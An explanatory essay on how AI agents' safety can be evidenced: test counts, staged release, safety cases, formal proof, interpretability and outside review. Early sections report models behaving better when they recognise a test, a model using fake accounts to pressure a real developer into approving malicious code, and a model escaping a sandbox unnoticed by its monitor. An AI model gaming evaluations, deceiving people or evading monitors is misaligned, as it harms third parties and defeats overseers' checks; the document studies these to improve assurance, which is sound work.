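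Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did. Agents' success rates moved substantially in one direction when they were told the correct objective and in the opposite direction when they were told a wrong one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The two studies are compatible, because peralice's line revealed what the benchmark was measuring. peralice's result comes from a single artificial task and a few days' work, but it is a reason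 to be careful with low cheating rates in tests that a model can recognise.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought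 nothing was real.

Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested. Repeating the same test cannot settle this. Researchers would need tests that models can't distinguish from real work, or records of real work.

### How the number of runs grows with the harm

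One could reasonably reply that few uses of AI need anything like aviation's standard. An assistant that drafts emails can fail once in 100 tasks and still be worth having. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that because human surgeons make mistakes too, even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients.

One can estimate how much testing a use requires from the harm that a failure would do. If a failure costs H and the user will accept an average loss of L per task, the highest acceptable failure rate is L/H, and the number of clean runs is

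n = 3H / L.

The table assumes that the user accepts an average loss of 10 cents per task.

| Cost of one failure | Acceptable failure rate | Clean runs | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |
| $10 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 820 years |

An agent that could do a hundred times as much harm needs a hundred times as many test runs. A company would need a day to test an agent that sends out replacement parcels, and a month to test one that changes expensive bookings. At this pace, it could not complete enough runs for an agent that could cause a $10 million accident. The table probably understates how many runs are needed for large accidents, because most people would rather have a million losses of $10 than one of $10 million.

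Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it. They reject the fixed limit that readers had attributed to them, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Gathering evidence through staged release

A developer can also collect evidence while the system does useful work. The developer might begin with low-stakes tasks and have a person approve every action, then reduce the checks as the system's record grows. If an agent that issues refunds gets 1 per cent of them wrong, the company will probably find out within a few hundred refunds, and reviewers will stop most of the mistakes before they reach customers.

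Real tasks also avoid some of the weaknesses of artificial ones. They match the actual use by definition, and a model that suspects a test will at least be facing the same situations in which its behaviour matters. But reviewers can count only the failures they notice. If they recognise a share d of all failures and see none in n tasks, the upper limit becomes

3 / (d × n).

If reviewers recognise nine in ten mistakes, finding none in 3,000 refunds supports an upper limit of about 1 in 900 on the mistake rate. But no number of refunds can establish a limit for a kind of mistake that reviewers never recognise.

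Companies increasingly use AI to monitor agents because people can't read everything that agents do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one of AISI's tests, an agent had to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can do, while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

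The figure leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape. Counting those, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a version without its normal safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. Still, a monitor that misses rule-breaking this often would be a poor basis for deciding when an agent can work unsupervised.

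A popular service can gather evidence faster than a laboratory. A model that handles 10 million tasks a day completes 300 million in a month, the number in the table's last row. It is harder to identify the failed tasks reliably before the next update.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest that regulators could openly accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life. Regulators would then be making a political decision about acceptable risk, without pretending that the tests had proved more than they did. This is easiest to defend when people can reverse the failures, as with a wrong refund. If a single failure could cause a disaster, even a closely supervised first stage exposes people to the event the trial is supposed to rule out.

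## Safety cases, formal proof and independent examination

A safety case is a written argument that an accident is very unlikely, set out so that other people can look for mistakes in it. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations because they can't test a station by running it until it has an accident. They argue instead from its design, its operating rules and tests of its parts. Google DeepMind has published a safety case for a frontier model, and Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. Outside reviewers found the evidence in both companies' documents too weak for some of the conclusions. Mathematical proof gives much firmer grounds for confidence, but so far only about things far simpler than a frontier model.

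### From nuclear power to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and, later, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Other industries later adopted safety cases. The railway standard EN 50129 requires one, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015). By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in the same standard notation.

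*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that a safety case needs: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, that the system is safe enough, rather than a process. A developer that shows only that it ran the best available tests still has to explain why the results mean the system is safe enough. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds.

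### A small case for a refund agent

Hawkins illustrates his method with an insulin pump. He defines every term in the main claim, lists the ways the pump could hurt a patient, and makes a separate claim about each. The same steps work for an airline that wants an AI agent to pay refunds without a person approving each one.

The main claim is that the agent is safe enough to handle refund requests of up to $200 from logged-in customers. "The agent" means one version of the model with one set of tools and instructions. "Safe enough" means that wrong payments cost the airline at most 10 cents per request on average, that customers who were wrongly refused get their money within a week, and that nobody sees another customer's data.

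| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds $200 | Inspection of the payment program, which rejects larger sums | The agent may have another way to pay |
| At most 1 request in 2,000 leads to a wrong payment | 6,000 requests handled under supervision, with no wrong payment found | Reviewers may miss some, and fraudsters may adapt |
| Wrongly refused customers get their money within a week | Records of appeals to staff | Some customers may give up instead of appealing |
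| The agent cannot open other customers' records | Tests of the database's access rules | Someone may log in with a stolen password |
| The list of hazards is complete | Past complaints and a review by staff | The agent may cause a new kind of harm |

By the 3/n rule from the previous section, 6,000 requests without a failure support the limit of 1 in 2,000. At that limit, wrong payments of up to $200 each cost an average of at most 10 cents per request.

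Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn a step a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a bank record of a $300 refund.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. If reviewers notice only nine wrong payments in ten, the limit rises to 1 in 1,800 and the cost to about 11 cents, which is too much. The airline would need about 6,700 clean requests instead of 6,000.
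- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference from it to the claim.

The weakest step in this case is the inference from 6,000 past requests to future ones. While staff approved every payment, fraudsters had little reason to study the agent. Once it works alone, a fraudster may find a false story that the agent accepts and use that story hundreds of times. More supervised requests would not remove this doubt, because they would also come from a period when staff approved every payment.

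Changing the design would help more. The airline could set the payment program to stop automatic refunds after $5,000 in a day and call a member of staff. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, the airline has accepted losses of $100 a day, so one successful attack would use up 50 days of accepted losses. That may still be too much, but the airline would know the most it could lose in a day. Hawkins wants safety cases to change designs in this way, not just describe a finished product.

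### Proposals for frontier AI

A frontier model has no short list of tasks, so its developer has to decide which harms the safety case should cover. Much of the later work on safety cases builds on a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, which focused on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

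Researchers at the UK's AISI turned some of these ideas into templates. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) covers the claim that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. It breaks this claim down by the ways a model could add to the risk, and makes a claim about each that evidence such as test results must support. It lists the assumption that the breakdown is complete as a separate "side-claim", like the last row of the airline's table.

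Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to support with tests, but it stops holding as models improve. Google DeepMind used it in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to address scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then argued from tests that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, and so could not cause severe harm by scheming.

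Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. In their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument but dispute both steps. They challenge the need for stealth by citing two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 produced 45 minutes of unintended orders that cost the firm more than $460 million.

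The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Google DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents and that its safety case covers only deliberate misconduct by a model. But its main claim was so broad that the reviewers could not tell whether it included ordinary mistakes.

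On the second step, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also note that some of these abilities make a product more useful, so developers are working to improve abilities that the argument relies on being absent. They recommend stating in advance which observations would invalidate the case.

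A developer can reduce this dependence by combining arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case that adds controls to Google DeepMind's argument. Many doubts that would defeat an inability argument alone matter less in this case, because the controls might still prevent harm. But no amount of evidence can settle the doubt that continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee.

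Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out most of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are one part of the evidence for that. Most proposals for frontier AI begin when the model is finished and rely on the developer's failure to find problems as evidence that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training, record each hazard and what the developer did about it, and continue until the model goes out of use.

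This is good advice where developers know which decisions make a model safer, but for hazards like deception they often don't. Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier AI lacks the standards that engineers in other industries use to derive detailed requirements.

### Developers' risk reports in 2026

Anthropic's publications come closest to a regular safety case. In a pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

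The reports are structured as arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that dangerous goals are unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It also claims that an assessment of the model found no such goals, and that the model could not have undermined the assessment. The last claim supports the one before it, because a clean assessment means little if the model could have manipulated it.

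In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This public revision for the worse is some evidence that the company's reports are more than advertising. The August report relies heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Several of its other claims treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence of good behaviour, which is reasonable only if Anthropic would have noticed the misconduct. Doubt about the claim on covert abilities would therefore weaken much of the report.

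METR, the non-profit evaluator, reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could contribute to the danger by greatly speeding up research, even before automating it fully.

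METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports, since the model's release, of it automating any key field of research. By METR's account, the February report's conclusion was right but inadequately supported. Inadequate support is a serious fault in a safety case because the same reasoning could give the wrong answer for the next model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the review does not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

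The reports also differ from an ordinary safety case in scope and timing. They deal with catastrophes, so an airline would learn almost nothing from them about wrong refunds. They appear on a schedule and usually cover models already in use, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety at each level of danger, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

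Even good test results provide little evidence that a company uses its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a management failure that no test of the filters would have revealed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point more generally. Aviation and nuclear regulators want evidence about the organisation as well as the product, and the Google DeepMind case provided evidence only about the product.

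### Confirmation bias and paper safety

Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe may mainly notice evidence that it is. Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, objects to them partly for this reason in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and related papers. Hobbs goes further, reporting research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

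Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". An article from the MIT Energy Initiative argues that the use of safety cases contributed heavily to the accident, because people wrote elaborate arguments instead of making the aircraft safe. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. These readings are compatible, since the safety case gave people false confidence when a good one could have saved the aircraft.

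Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, reviewing her paper, calls this a bold statement. Drilling at sea is dangerous under any regulations, so comparing it with a different industry shows little about safety cases. One would have to compare the same industry before and after it adopted safety cases, or similar companies with and without them.

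Defenders reply that the problem is not specific to safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) regard confirmation bias as a credible risk but point out that people could question whether any safety activity works. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knows companies that present the same evidence for the same equipment with and without a safety case, and sees no systematic difference in how assessors treat it, though this is one practitioner's impression. It is still an open question whether safety cases reduce accidents.

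Hawkins proposes that engineers stop after writing each level of the argument and look for reasons why it might be wrong before going on to the next, and that independent reviewers then examine the whole. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to show that Gemini was not safe to deploy by writing three "counter-cases" against the original argument. Clymer and colleagues had suggested something similar, called a risk case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But this is hardly a reason not to use one as a check, and the counter-cases did expose assumptions that the developer had left unsupported.

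Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Without a written argument, though, it is harder to tell whether the evidence is sufficient. The reviewers could challenge Google DeepMind's assumption about stealth because the company had written it down.

### Why confidence in the whole is hard to calculate

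It would be convenient if a safety case ended with a number, such as 95 per cent confidence that the main claim is true. Suppose the airline is 95 per cent sure of each of its five supporting claims and needs all of them. If the claims are independent, its confidence in the whole is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If they are not, it could be anywhere in the range

1 − 5 × 0.05 ≤ confidence ≤ 0.95,

which is from 75 to 95 per cent. That range is narrow enough to be useful. With 50 claims, though, the independent figure would be 8 per cent and the possible range would run from 0 to 95. A longer and more careful case can therefore appear less convincing than a short one that leaves things out.

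The 95 per cent for each claim is also hard to justify. The airline can calculate a figure for wrong payments, but it has to judge how confident to be that its list of hazards is complete. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the failure to capture confidence and uncertainty as a standard criticism of assurance cases.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered calculating how strongly each test supported Google DeepMind's claims, by comparing the chance of the observed results if a claim was true with the chance if it was false. They used labels such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of publishing figures, because the estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. In addition, no formula for combining results could settle the main dispute, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

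The Assurance 2.0 method aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Engineers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk and explain why. A decision-maker at the airline would probably learn more from reading that fraudsters may adapt than from a figure of 77 per cent. But two cases are difficult to compare without a common number, and someone still has to decide which doubts are credible.

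### What a mathematical proof covers

A proof can cover every possible situation of a certain kind, including those that nobody would think of testing. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near a target level. Each minute it halves the distance x between the actual level and the target, while outside disturbances move the level by at most 1 cm. If x is at most 2 cm now, then a minute later it is at most

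½ × 2 + 1 = 2 cm.

The same holds for every later minute. One line of arithmetic therefore proves that the level will never be more than 2 cm off, which no number of test runs could prove.

ARIA, the British research agency, wants to make such guarantees possible for much more complicated systems. Its Safeguarded AI programme combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the surroundings behave, including what is uncertain about them. In the example, it contains the rule that disturbances are at most 1 cm. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that acting raises the probability of harm by no more than one in a million compared with doing nothing. The verifier checks a proof certificate, which, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, shows that a controller combined with the world model satisfies the specification.

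Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one. In the tank example, someone had to think of the 2 cm limit, but anyone can confirm that it works. People can therefore use powerful AI systems to search for certificates without having to trust those systems, as long as the checking program is small and correct.

When the programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple, its plan, *Safeguarded AI*, included a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only when its actions came with such a proof. Ammann's May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for changing course. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building mathematical tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society's software and infrastructure harder to break, starting with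 cybersecurity. Some of the early theoretical projects have closed, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

There is a precedent in security. In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The verified software included the core of an operating system called seL4. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of expert work, which AI could greatly reduce.

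The usual objection is that nobody has proved the world model or the specification. If a pump fails and moves the water by 3 cm in a minute, the proof is still correct, but the level can be 4 cm off. The overall guarantee is only as strong as

risk ≤ risk allowed by the proof + chance that the world model is wrong.

If the proof puts the risk at no more than one in a million but engineers see a 1 per cent chance that they have left something important out of the world model, they can't claim a total risk below about 1 per cent. Improving the world model could lower that figure far more than further work on the proof.

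Ammann accepts that as proofs grow, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore developing ways for people to examine them, such as software that searches for surprising cases a specification allows. It also plans monitors that raise an alarm when what happens in the real world disagrees with the world model, but these measures only reduce the problem.

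Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can handle the complexity of general-purpose neural networks. This is a strong objection to proving that a frontier model is safe, but a weaker one to ARIA's present plan, which mostly concerns software and control systems that AI helps to build. In the refund agent example, the airline could prove that its payment program never sends more than $200, but it could not easily prove that the agent pays only customers who deserve a refund, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a convincing doctor's note.

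### Evidence from inside a model

Many safety claims are about what a model is able or inclined to do, but tests record only what it does. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider this gap one of the deepest in the Google DeepMind safety case. Interpretability research could help fill it by showing which internal processes produce a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite a proposal to use this understanding as qualitative evidence in a safety case. In its policy, Anthropic plans to make interpretability a meaningful part of its alignment assessments once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research.

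At present, such evidence is more useful for raising doubts about a claim than for resolving them. If researchers find that a model represents a test as a test and behaves differently because of it, they have a strong reason to doubt any claim that relies on that test. Failing to find this is weaker evidence in the claim's favor, because their methods may have missed the relevant process.

To see how much weaker, suppose that 10 per cent of models have some hidden fault, and that a method for looking inside them raises an alarm for 80 per cent of faulty models and 10 per cent of sound ones. If it raises no alarm for a new model, the chance of a fault falls from 10 per cent to

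0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

That would be useful in a safety case. But researchers can measure the 80 per cent detection rate only on models with known faults, usually ones they planted themselves. If faults that arise naturally look different and the method catches only 30 per cent of them, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. Interpretability therefore suits a supporting role, making a conclusion from other evidence somewhat more or less likely.

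### What outside examiners can see

Outsiders can check a risk report's reasoning by reading it, and can also check its facts by testing the model. How much they can check either way depends mainly on the developer.

| Examiner | What it could examine | Who decided on access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | Reports and other material that the public cannot see | Anthropic |
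| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues | Google DeepMind's published documents | No permission needed |
| AISI, testing models | Some models before release | The developer |

For the 2025 pilot, METR received drafts with and without the passages Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so it could judge whether the missing passages mattered, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By contrast, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had to guess at basic facts, such as whether "internal deployment" meant use by one team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, but nobody at Google could have stopped them from publishing.

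Anthropic's policy has fairly strong rules on independence. Reviewers and their organisations must have no financial interest in the company, and the people involved must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They also comment on whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

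The rules on money are looser. They advise against reviewers whose income depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so one that got 90 per cent of its income from them might still qualify. They also don't cover a reviewer's donors, although several of the largest funders of safety research have been investors in Anthropic. A reviewer in either position could be honest, but readers would want to know about the funding.

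Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the report omits important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The policy's threshold for a dramatic speed-up is roughly a doubling, and Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Anthropic's record of changes, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to demand a review and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not asked for a review.

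Testing before release gives outsiders information earlier but no power to stop a release. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before it came out, and Anthropic reports that the results agreed with its own conclusion that the model remained well below its engineers in AI research. AISI examined an early version of Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to it. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. American developers have been told to hire outside auditors by the end of December. These auditors could make examination more regular if they get access similar to METR's and can publish what they find.

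Time also limits independent review. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. Six people, each working about one day a week, took three months to review Google DeepMind's case, and their review covered one kind of risk from one model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about two months apart, so a three-month review of 5.1 would have ended after 5.2 had replaced it. Reviewers might keep up by starting during development and then examining only what has changed since the last version, but they would need continuous access to the developer's records, not just a copy of the finished report. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues leave review during development for future work.
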